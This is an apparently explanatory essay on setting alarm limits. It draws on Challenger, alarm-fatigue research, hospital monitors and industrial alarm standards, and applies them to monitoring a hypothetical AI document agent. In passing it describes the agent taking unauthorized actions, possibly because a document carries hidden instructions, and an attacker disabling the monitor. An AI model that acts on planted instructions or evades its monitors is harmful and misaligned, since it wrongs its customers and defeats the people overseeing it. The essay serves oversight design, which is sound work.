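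The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained drift differently in an influential 1997 article. He pictured an organization's work as moving around in a space bounded by bankruptcy, more work than the staff can manage, and accidents. Managers push the work away from high costs and staff push it away from high effort, so it tends to move toward accidents. People feel the cost and effort every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it.

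Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook describes "practical drift", in which each group slowly adapts the written procedures to its own work. This causes no trouble until the groups have to depend on one another to have followed the original rules.

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) focuses on how drift builds up over time. As Barkett, Graham and colleagues summarize his argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), organizations under lasting competitive pressure move toward the edge of safe operation in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to justify.

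The theories have different implications for a written limit. If Rasmussen is right, a limit of 18 on the document agent's daily mean should help a lot, because it makes a hidden boundary visible. On Vaughan's account, the staff might reach 18, hold a proper meeting and sincerely conclude that 18 had been too cautious. On Snook's account, the limit would stay at 18 in the manual while the weekend shift got used to restarting the agent without checking the limit. On Dekker's account, the company might raise the limit from 18 to 19 and later to 20, comparing each new value only with the previous one. All three failures could happen in the same company, so a written limit would need some protection against each.

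### What accident cases can establish

Investigators studied the O-rings closely because Challenger was lost. When a team accepts a rising metric and nothing happens, usually nobody writes a report. Barkett and colleagues, who also discuss the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, say that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Estimating the danger would also require cases in which people accepted drift without harm and cases in which they stopped work unnecessarily.

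The Commission's report contains one such comparison. At a review in March 1984, an engineer from another contractor said that hot gas had also regularly got through the putty in the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with similar joints, and that the Titan had flown with more than a thousand joints without a failure. He still thought the Shuttle's joints were more likely to fail, partly because the secondary ring wasn't fully reliable. But an engineer who knew about the Titan had some reason to think hot gas near a seal could be harmless.

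Safe flights are evidence of safety, though often weak evidence, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. The Shuttle had made 24 flights without losing a vehicle before Challenger. If the risk was the same on each flight, that record all but rules out a 50% chance of loss per flight, but at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a chance of up to about 12%. The six flights that followed the launch constraint, taken alone, are compatible with a chance of up to 39%.

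In 2023, Sedlar and co-authors published a systematic review of 33 studies of normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. According to Barkett and colleagues, the review found consistent evidence of the pattern in every industry. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to NASA, but the review can't show how common the pattern is or how much it adds to the risk of an accident, because it only included studies that had applied the concept. Those studies would probably leave out a plant where somebody noticed a drifting metric and promptly fixed the cause.

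### Experiments on shifting standards

Experiments avoid this selection problem, since researchers see what every participant does. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students' judgments didn't change.

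The first study analyzed only 21 participants, but several larger ones found the same effect. It persisted when the researchers told 39 students beforehand what would happen to the dots. In a study with 91 students, the researchers asked some to stay consistent, and asked others the same while also offering $10 to each of the five most consistent. On the researchers' statistical measure, the shift was smaller with the payment but still clear, and the request alone didn't reduce it. Students also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject more borderline research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

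These people became stricter as the problem became rarer. The opposite seems to have happened at NASA, where O-ring damage was becoming more common. Levari and colleagues also ran one study, with 22 students, in which blue dots became more common, rising from 6% to 50% of the total. The students became less likely to call a given dot blue. If people judge anomaly scores in the same way, their standards would loosen as strange sessions became more frequent. A study of 22 students judging colored dots is weak evidence for this, but it does fit the accident cases.

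Research on vigilance (watching for rare events) and visual search suggests the opposite. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and co-authors, participants searching X-ray images of luggage missed far more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. They could tell weapons from harmless objects about as well as before, but they needed stronger evidence to report a weapon.

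Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found a likely reason for the conflict. They repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed the answers of 51 people, each of whom did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people without feedback called more dots blue, as in the earlier studies, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue, as in the baggage experiment. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed in either case.

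Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and so say "yes" less often. In a second experiment, 48 people judged shapes instead of colors. Feedback had the same effect, but people who had started with feedback kept their cautious standard after the feedback stopped, so the usual shift toward more "yes" answers didn't appear.

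Somebody who reviews the document agent's sessions is in neither situation, because she usually learns whether she was right only when she raises an alarm and her colleagues investigate. The mistakes she sees are therefore mostly false alarms. If Lyu and colleagues' explanation is right, this should make her more reluctant to raise the next alarm, although they didn't test this kind of one-sided feedback.

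In these studies the underlying mix changed, but participants judged one item at a time. Massey and Wu (2005) studied a task closer to reading a chart. Participants saw a series of red and blue balls and estimated the probability that the process behind them had switched from mostly red to mostly blue. They knew how likely a switch was at each step and how much the two mixtures differed. People responded strongly to the balls they saw but not enough to these two facts, so they tended to overreact when switches were rare and the mixtures were similar, and to underreact when switches were common and the mixtures were very different.

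For example, if a fault has a 2% chance of starting each day and makes high readings 1.5 times as likely once it starts, then by Bayes' rule three high readings in a row raise the probability of a fault to only about 13%. If the daily chance is 20% and a fault makes high readings nine times as likely, the same three readings raise it to more than 99%. People's estimates in the two cases would probably differ much less.

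Faults in the document agent are rare and its daily means are noisy, so this result predicts that staff will overreact to a few high readings, whereas NASA's managers underreacted. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in an experiment lose little or nothing by saying that something has changed, while NASA would have had to stop flying. Another possible reason is that participants read a few dozen or a few hundred signals in one sitting, while NASA's managers spent four years defending earlier decisions to colleagues. Overreaction also rarely causes the kind of accident that gets investigated, so accident cases would underrepresent it even if it were common.

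None of these experiments compared people with and without a stated limit. The closest evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who found that people drew the line between blue and purple in different places without feedback, and agreed much more when feedback taught them where the researchers had drawn it. That suggests that a shared definition makes people more consistent with one another. But even with feedback, people's standards moved when blue dots became rare. A written limit might hold better than one learned by trial and error, because checking whether 17 is above 16 requires no judgment.

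A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could show three groups the same slowly rising score and record when each person pauses the system. One group would have no limit, another a written limit, and the third a limit that members could override if they gave a reason. Pausing would need to have a downside for participants, because otherwise the test would leave out the pressure that seems to have mattered most at NASA.

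### Operators and developers of AI systems

There is even less evidence about people who run AI systems. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten weren't monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, after the fact. Hardly any of the radiologists used statistical methods that track a model's inputs or outputs.

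Participants also said it was unclear what counts as an "AI adverse event" and how to escalate one. A hospital can't set a limit on adverse events until it has defined them. Some systems ask radiologists to click a button to agree or disagree with the AI. One radiologist objected that some people never click, and that others click more often for errors than for correct results. An error rate based on those clicks could rise either because the AI got worse or because more people started using the button.

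Chow and colleagues interviewed only 16 people, chosen for their experience of AI or interest in it. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of them. Radiologists with less interest in AI might well monitor it less. In an earlier survey that the study cites, 58.4% of 185 respondents weren't comparing the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's. The interviews show that many hospitals have no defined limit, but Chow and colleagues report no case in which a metric drifted and somebody had to decide what to do.

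Barkett and colleagues apply normalization of deviance to the companies that develop AI. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to release products, false confidence from earlier successes, structural secrecy, and the weakening of independent oversight. NASA had mature procedures to drift away from, but AI is so new, they argue, that no long-tested standard exists, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. Similarly, if nobody has set a limit for an anomaly score, a high score doesn't count as a deviation, and nobody has to approve it.

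They doubt that more rules would be enough, because people can follow every rule and still drift, as the engineers in NASA's reviews did. That warning is fair for limits that are open to interpretation. It applies less to a limit that pauses an agent automatically, although somebody still has to decide whether to restart it.

Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy and present no new data. As signs of drift, they cite researchers leaving AI companies over safety concerns and companies revising their own safety policies. They admit that these signs would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". They add that AI developers are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that an AI system's failures are harder to recognize and measure than erosion on a rubber ring.

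They suggest a way to tell learning from normalization. Companies that are learning should change their policies after new information about safety, while those that are normalizing deviance should change them after competitive events, such as a rival's release, and tend to make them more permissive. The company with the document agent could apply the same test to its limit. Raising it from 18 to 20 looks like learning if the company's records show that it first checked 50 sessions and found them harmless, but like normalization if it made the change the day before a customer's deadline with no new evidence.

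## Do explicit limits fail through false alarms?

Explicit limits can fail through false alarms, and sometimes have in hospitals and control rooms. If faults are rare, nearly all alarms are false even when the detector is good. People who have experienced many false alarms may respond to later ones slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. This is a good reason to avoid badly chosen limits, but a much weaker reason to have none.

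### Ten bad sessions in 100,000

Suppose the document agent now runs 100,000 sessions a day, and 10 of them go badly wrong. Its monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the normal ones. On an average day, that gives 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, one day's alarms take 84 hours.

The monitor classifies about 99% of all sessions correctly, but most of its alarms are false because normal sessions outnumber bad ones by about 10,000 to 1. If it still detected 90% of bad sessions, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be real.

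The company could raise the limit or run a second check on the sessions that the monitor flags. In the table, the scores of normal and bad sessions are assumed to follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The second check is assumed to have the same error rates as the monitor, and its errors are assumed to be independent of the monitor's.

| Alarm rule | Bad sessions flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
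|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Higher limit, 0.1% false alarm rate | 7.0 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Higher limit, 0.01% false alarm rate | 4.6 | 10 | 31% |
| Original limit plus second check | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

The highest limit and the second check leave the same number of false alarms, but the highest limit misses more than half of the bad sessions, while the second check misses only about a fifth. The second check also adds little computing, since it runs on only 1% of sessions. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic used a similar arrangement to cut the extra computing for its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%.

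The assumption that the second check is independent of the monitor is doubtful. If the monitor flags handwritten contracts because they look unusual, a second check that uses similar features will probably flag them too. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, 500 false alarms would remain, and only 1.6% of the remaining alarms would be real. A useful second check therefore needs different information, such as whether the amounts the agent filed match those in the original document.

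Even the original limit could be worth keeping. It raises about 111 false alarms for each bad session it finds, so under the decision rule from signal detection theory, it is better than no alarms if missing a bad session is more than 111 times as bad as a false alarm. But the rule applies only if somebody responds to every alarm.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested that assumption. They gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

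Matching works poorly for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and she responds to a random 25% of them, she ignores three quarters of the real problems. In later laboratory experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the underlying data, though the workload from other tasks still affected how they responded.

If the company's staff matched in this way, they would look into about 9 of the 1,009 alarms a day under the original limit and find a bad session about once every 12 days. These figures are a guess, because Bliss and colleagues didn't test alarms that were true less than 25% of the time. With the highest limit in the table, staff would find about 1.4 bad sessions a day, even though the monitor flags only half as many bad sessions as it does under the original limit. With the second check, they would find 3.6 a day. The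 best limit for a reviewer who checks every alarm may therefore be too low for real staff.

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon used 35 comparisons from 16 studies to find when an imperfect automated aid becomes worse than no aid. They estimated that aids tend to help if they are right more than about 70% of the time. In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 12 studies and a measure of how much performance changed. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

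The 70% is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including the normal cases in which it stays silent, not the share of alarms that are real. By that measure, the document agent's monitor scores 99%, and a monitor that never gave an alarm would score 99.99%. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The software passed the 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft that it had correctly ignored, and failed if they counted none.

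They also found no statistically reliable link between performance and the share of alerts that were real. In one study, an aid helped students search a display even though only 23% of its alerts were real. In another, 56% of the alerts were real, but students did much worse with the aid than without it. Those students were also flying a simulated aircraft, which may be why the false alerts hurt their performance so much.

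### Alarms at the bedside

Hospitals have the best data on alarms in daily use. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

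Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the recording leads, accounted for 45% of these alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest were too.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, after excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

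A badly chosen limit can set off thousands of alarms for a single patient. One hospital patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, but nobody changed the default alarm limit of 130. Over six days, the monitor gave 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, which the staff already knew about. Counting all types, it averaged 211 alarms an hour.

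Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded. They do describe a 2010 death in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. US government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. In 2015, however, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues wrote in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that little empirical data supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals. They filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when a patient's monitor had given more needless alarms in the previous two hours. Busy shifts could explain part of that, since they might produce both more alarms and slower responses.

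A larger study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found that fewer than 1% of alarms required action. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, puts the figure at 50 out of 11,745, or about 0.4%, which is even lower than the 0.9% of the document agent's alarms that are real. It reports an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes. But for alarms that indicated a potentially lethal rhythm, HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives a response time of 1.2 minutes. Nurses seem to learn which alarms matter, and this works as long as a dangerous event sets off one of those alarms.

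### Too many alarms at once

False alarms and alarm floods are different problems. On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. Many of these alarms must have been true, because a disturbance in one part of a refinery soon pushes temperatures, pressures and levels elsewhere past their limits.

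In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive concluded that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also listed a valve that was shut while the control system showed it open, displays that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The accident is therefore evidence that too many alarms can keep operators from noticing an important one, but it doesn't show that fewer alarms would have prevented the accident.

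The same could happen to the document agent. If its link to the customer database failed, thousands of sessions might cross their limits within minutes, and every alarm would be correct. Raising every limit would be the wrong response, because the staff need to hear about the failure, though only once.

Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts in security operations centers, who watch for attacks on computer networks, face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They also cite a figure that 71% of analysts experience burnout, but burnout has many causes, so this is poor evidence about alarms. The article doesn't measure how many attacks analysts miss because of overload.

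They expect reviewing AI agents to be harder in one respect, because reviewers need to know the agent's field as well as have practice in sorting alerts. If a bank's agent turns down a new client, for example, the reviewer has to know enough about banking to judge whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

### What each remedy gains and loses

The simplest response to too many alarms is to widen the limit. For the patient with 211 alarms an hour, Drew and colleagues suggest a heart-rate limit of 150, which would have removed most of the high-rate alarms. It would also have removed the warning if the rate had climbed to 145 for a new reason. They propose that the monitor display a prompt to raise the limit when a patient's usual rate is above it, and another to restore the default once treatment has brought the rate down. Without the second prompt, the limit could stay at 150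 for a patient whose normal rate is now 90.

Many default limits could probably be loosened somewhat, because manufacturers deliberately choose settings that let through many false alarms, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia* simulated blood-oxygen alarms for infants at home with a chronic lung disease. Wider limits, added delays or both reduced the number of alarms and still caught potentially critical drops in oxygen.

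Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of past data which found that lengthening the delay before an alarm from 5 to 15 seconds could have cut alarms by 70%, but which had no data on how the longer delay would affect patients. At the time, Drew and colleagues were completing a randomized trial of a 20-second delay combined with a blood-oxygen limit of 88% instead of 90%, to test whether the changes would reduce alarms without harming patients.

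How long an alarm can safely be delayed depends on how quickly harm follows. Drew and colleagues calculated that if the alarm for ventricular tachycardia waited 10 seconds, it would sound for only 25 of the 168 true episodes, and if it waited 30 seconds, for only 12. But those 12 were the cardiac arrests, and each would have gone half a minute without an alarm, so they rejected the longer delay. They recommended a one-minute delay for alarms for a heart-trace change that can indicate poor blood supply, because 91% of these alarms ended within a minute and the condition they are meant to detect lasts longer.

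A delay makes sense for the document agent's daily mean, because one more day of slightly worse filing does limited damage. It is a bad idea for an agent that can send a payment or delete a file in a single step. Requiring anomalies to persist can also hide most of the real ones, as it did in Dhyani and Mukherjea's cloud study.

Muting an alarm is safe only if responding to it has no value. In the 1960s, doctors thought that certain extra heartbeats led to fatal rhythms, so manufacturers built alarms for them and nurses gave drugs when the alarms sounded. In 1989 a large trial found more deaths among patients who got such drugs than among those who got a placebo. The alarms remained in use after the treatment ended, and 25 years later monitors still generated about 855,000 of them in the San Francisco study, though the hospital had silenced them by then. Muting even these alarms has a drawback,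 because in patients on certain drugs the extra beats can be an early sign of a dangerous rhythm.

After the study, the hospital also muted the alarm for a slower abnormal rhythm that guidelines say needs no treatment. That alarm had sounded 4,361 times in the month, was false about 95% of the time, and never accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest. Muting an alarm on this evidence is very different from a tired nurse switching one off because she can't stand the noise. US regulators have warned of deaths after staff silenced monitors. A manager who doesn't know about the silencing will think the limit is still working.

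Grouping reduces repeated alarms about one problem. Drew and colleagues recommend that a monitor signal only when atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, starts and when it stops. That could have left only a handful of alarms for the patient who had 15,296 of them. At the document agent's company, software could combine the thousands of alarms from a failed database link into one incident. But an unrelated fault can end up in the same group. If one of the affected sessions also contained a forged invoice, staff might repair the link and close the incident without opening that session.

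Automated triage, in which software checks each alarm before a person sees it, could help the most. In 91% of the bedside monitors' false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one of the seven available leads. If software had rejected all of those alarms and no true ones, the share of stopped-heart alarms that were real would have risen from about 33% to 84%.

Nobody has shown that automated triage would never reject a true alarm. When the lower chambers of the heart stop, the upper chambers can go on producing small waves, and software that mistook these for heartbeats would silence the alarm during a real cardiac arrest. For this reason, the US standard for heart monitors sets a minimum size for a heartbeat signal. Automated triage needs to be tested on known bad cases, just like the original alarm, and staff should keep reviewing a sample of the alarms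 it rejects.

Studies of these remedies in practice mostly measure the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reviewed nine intensive-care studies and found that alarm burden fell, but the studies rarely measured patient outcomes. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found it uncertain which remedies work best and whether the improvements last. A trial also has to count missed emergencies, because even switching off the monitors would reduce the number of alarms.

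*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses received a manual on managing alarms. Other changes during that time could explain some of the improvement. Even with the manual, nurses silenced, ignored or answered late more than half of the alarms.

### Is it safer to have no limit?

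There is clear evidence that badly chosen limits waste time, slow down responses and can hide a real emergency. Showing that having no limit is safer would require comparing people who have unreliable alarms with people who have none. The hospital studies didn't make this comparison, but the experiments that Rein and colleagues analyzed did. Only 2 of the 12 studies found any case where people did worse with the imperfect aid than without it, and both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. In the other ten, the aid helped or made little difference.

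Those experiments were short, and real events were far more common in them than in intensive care or among the document agent's sessions. They also suggest that an unreliable alarm could be worse than none if it keeps interrupting someone who has other important work. A limit could also do harm by making people rely on it. A nurse who would otherwise look in every ten minutes might wait for the alarm instead, and if it failed to sound, she could discover a problem later than she would have without the monitor.

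If the company's monitor is that bad, removing the alarm may be right. The company can keep logging the score, and staff can use the time they save to review a random sample of sessions. But a random sample is a poor way to find rare faults. If staff checked nine random sessions a day, they would find one of the ten daily bad sessions about once every three years. If they checked nine of the 1,009 alarms instead, they would find one about every 12 days.

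Leaving the score on a chart without a limit doesn't solve the problem either. Only nine of the 1,009 sessions above the original limit are bad, with or without the limit, so someone who picks sessions from the chart will find that nearly all of them are harmless. She can tire of them just as she would tire of alarms, but without a limit her manager has no count of false alarms from which to tell that this is happening.

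## What does safety engineering require of an alarm limit?

In safety engineering, an alarm limit has to leave staff enough time to prevent harm. A limit based only on scores from normal operation controls how many false alarms they get, but not how long they have to act, which could be two days or two minutes. Safety engineers therefore identify the harm and work out how fast it could happen and how long a response takes before setting the limit. The most detailed rules come from the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, and some of the strictest from nuclear power.

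### What counts as an alarm

Process engineers mostly rely on three documents. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016. IEC 62682 is an international standard based on ISA-18.2. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported that the association released the guide's fourth edition in late 2024.

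ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) gives the standard's definition of an alarm as a sound or visible signal that alerts an operator to a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, by the safety consultancy exida, goes through this definition phrase by phrase. On this reading, crossing a limit doesn't trigger an alarm if it only writes a line in a log. The definition also excludes messages for managers or maintenance engineers, and "pump stopped" messages if pumps stop in normal operation.

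An automatic shutdown isn't an alarm in this sense, because no person has to respond. Engineers call it a trip and give it a separate limit, usually further from normal than the alarm's. *OperAItor* (2026), a benchmark in which language models operate a simulated chemical plant, likewise has 22 alarms whose limits are reached before those of the protective systems. The alarms give the models information but don't determine the response, and acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the plant.

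### The review behind each alarm

ISA-18.2 also requires companies to review their alarms one by one, a process called rationalization. *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, from the control-equipment maker Rockwell Automation, lists the steps. The team checks that the proposed alarm is valid and asks what would happen if nobody acted. It then records the likely cause, how an operator can confirm it, the right correction and the time available. After that it assigns a priority and a class, and it chooses the alarm limit only in the seventh step.

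Suppose the document agent can now change customer records, and the company wants an alarm on its unauthorized actions. The likely causes are a faulty update or a document with hidden instructions. The consequence is wrong customer data. A named person on each shift has to respond by pausing the agent and restoring the records.

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, an advice page from HSE, the British safety regulator, has the same two requirements. Every alarm needs a defined response, and its limit must leave operators enough time to carry out that response before the situation gets worse. exida notes that US investigators cited the lack of alarm rationalization as a contributing factor in a 2018 gas-well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers.

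An alarm that a company relies on to reduce the risk of a major accident is a "highly managed alarm" under IEC 62682, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. Such alarms need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary ones.

### Working back from harm

In 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed, and the vapor exploded. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which regulators and industry produced afterwards, includes worked examples of alarm limits for such tanks. In one, the tank's overfill level is 20.4 meters, and the level can rise by at most 2.43 meters an hour. The company timed its staff in emergency exercises and allows a cautious ten minutes to stop the flow. The level can rise 0.4 meters in that time, so the highest alarm is at 20.0 meters. A lower alarm at 19.6 meters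 gives staff another ten minutes, and they normally stop filling at 19.2 meters.

A faster response allows a limit closer to the danger. In another example, an automatic trip can stop the flow within two minutes, and its limit is only 8 centimeters below the overfill level.

The examples mention extra allowances for surges in the level but have no separate term for errors in the gauge. With one added, the general rule is

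$$\text{alarm limit} = \text{unsafe value} - (\text{fastest credible rise} \times \text{time to detect and respond}) - \text{measurement error}$$

Now take the agent's unauthorized actions, again with invented numbers. The agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and staff can reverse 20 bad ones an hour, so the damage starts to pile up once the unauthorized-action rate passes 2.0%. In tests with deliberately faulty versions, the rate never rose by more than 0.1 percentage points an hour. Detecting a rise and stopping the agent takes five hours, and a reading can be 0.2 points too low. The limit is then

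$$2.0 - (0.1 \times 5) - 0.2 = 1.3\%$$

At a reading of 1.3%, the true rate could already be 1.5%, and five hours later it could be 2.0%.

The last two terms depend on each other. For the true rate to be at most 0.2 points above the reading 95% of the time, each reading has to cover about 9,000 actions, or nine hours of work. A nine-hour average lags about 4.5 hours behind a steady rise, which leaves staff only half an hour of the five hours to respond. If they need three hours, the total is 7.5 hours and the limit falls to 1.05%. A three-hour average has a larger error, about 0.34 points, but it lags by only 1.5 hours and allows a limit of about 1.2%.

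The limit may also produce too many false alarms to be usable. If the agent's normal unauthorized-action rate were 1.2%, about one nine-hour reading in five would exceed the 1.3% limit by chance. Raising the limit to 1.6% would reduce these false alarms, but the alarm could then come too late. The company would do better to make the agent more reliable or the response faster. For instance, if an automatic pause cut the total time from five hours to one, the limit could safely be 1.7%.

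A company can calculate the lowest limit that keeps false alarms to a number staff can tolerate, and the highest limit that is safe given the harm. If the lowest workable limit is above the highest safe one, no alarm on that metric can meet both requirements.

### How far to rely on the person who responds

The fuel storage standards split the response into four tasks: noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do, and doing it. The operator must be able to finish all four in the available time, even if they are new or have never seen that alarm before. If the operator might have to ask a supervisor what to do, the company should be cautious about relying on the alarm. For the document agent, the relevant case is probably a new employee at 2 a.m. on a Sunday who may not know whether she is allowed to pause the agent.

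Even trained operators sometimes fail to respond correctly to an alarm. HSE's *Control systems* gives a typical failure probability of 1 in 10 for a well-designed system, and 1 in 100 at best if the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If the document agent had 20 dangerous faults a year and the alarm sounded every time, staff would miss or mishandle two of them on average at the typical rate. If that is too many, the company needs another protection as well.

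The fuel storage standards also require an alarm's sensor to be independent of whatever caused the problem and of other protective systems. If the agent and its monitor run in the same cloud account, one outage could leave the agent's last actions unchecked, and an attacker who gained control of the account could disable the monitor.

### Deadbands and delays

Readings near a limit can set off an alarm repeatedly. With a limit of 1.3%, successive readings of 1.31%, 1.29% and 1.32% would trigger two alarms for what is probably one problem. A deadband prevents this by requiring the reading to move back past the limit by a set margin before the alarm clears. For example, the alarm might sound at 1.3% but clear only below 1.2%.

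Musa's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* says that repeating alarms may account for around half of all alarms at a typical plant. It lists EEMUA 191's recommended deadbands as 5% of the measuring range for flow, 2% for pressure and level, and 1% for temperature. *Taming the wild alarm system*, a guide from the software vendor Octave, suggests about 5% for level instead. Both treat these numbers as starting points. The document agent's anomaly score is unbounded, so it has no measuring range and these percentages can't be applied to it. It makes more sense to follow Octave's more general advice and make the deadband larger than the signal's normal noise.

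An on-delay holds an alarm back until the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time. OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes an electric motor that briefly draws a large current when it starts. That spike is normal, but a lasting high current is a problem, and an on-delay lets the alarm sound only for the lasting one. An off-delay lets the alarm sound at once but keeps it active for a while after the reading returns to normal, so a string of short alarms becomes one long one.

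Octave describes an alarm that lasted 15 seconds or less in 93% of its activations. An on-delay of 30 seconds would have removed more than 96% of the activations, and an off-delay of one minute about 72%. But an on-delay reduces the time available to respond. Octave recommends a default on-delay of zero and individual review before adding one to a high-priority alarm.

The same applies to detectors that wait for several positive results in a row. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes a machine-learning detector for unstable flow in pipelines. As a starting point, it suggests checking every five minutes and alerting after two to four consecutive positives, which delays the alert by 5 to 15 minutes. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) recommends choosing the delay and the threshold together. In the unauthorized-action example, each extra hour of delay lowers the safe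 limit by 0.1 points, so a company that later adds a delay to reduce the number of alarms should also lower the limit.

### How many alarms one person can handle

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a British chemical engineering institution, lists targets from the standards.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | Over 2 |
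| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | Over 20 |

An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than about ten alarms in ten minutes. An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the same average from EEMUA 191, and quotes an account of a 12-hour shift at an Esso plant in which investigators counted 8,500 alarms, or about 12 a minute.

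At one alarm every ten minutes, a reviewer would get 144 a day. The 1,009 daily alarms from the document agent's original session limit come to seven every ten minutes, well into the "poor" range. The guidance also recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If a much larger share have high priority, either the plant is very unsafe or somebody has assigned the priorities badly.

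These are industry benchmarks rather than proven safe rates. IChemE warns that they apply to large plants with central control rooms and that other plants may need to adjust them. It also notes that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, so a good average doesn't show that the alarms help when something goes wrong. Nixon and Johnson, two inspectors at the British regulator, add that interpreting alarm metrics requires meaningful input from the people who use the system.

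### Nuclear limits that apply before anything breaks

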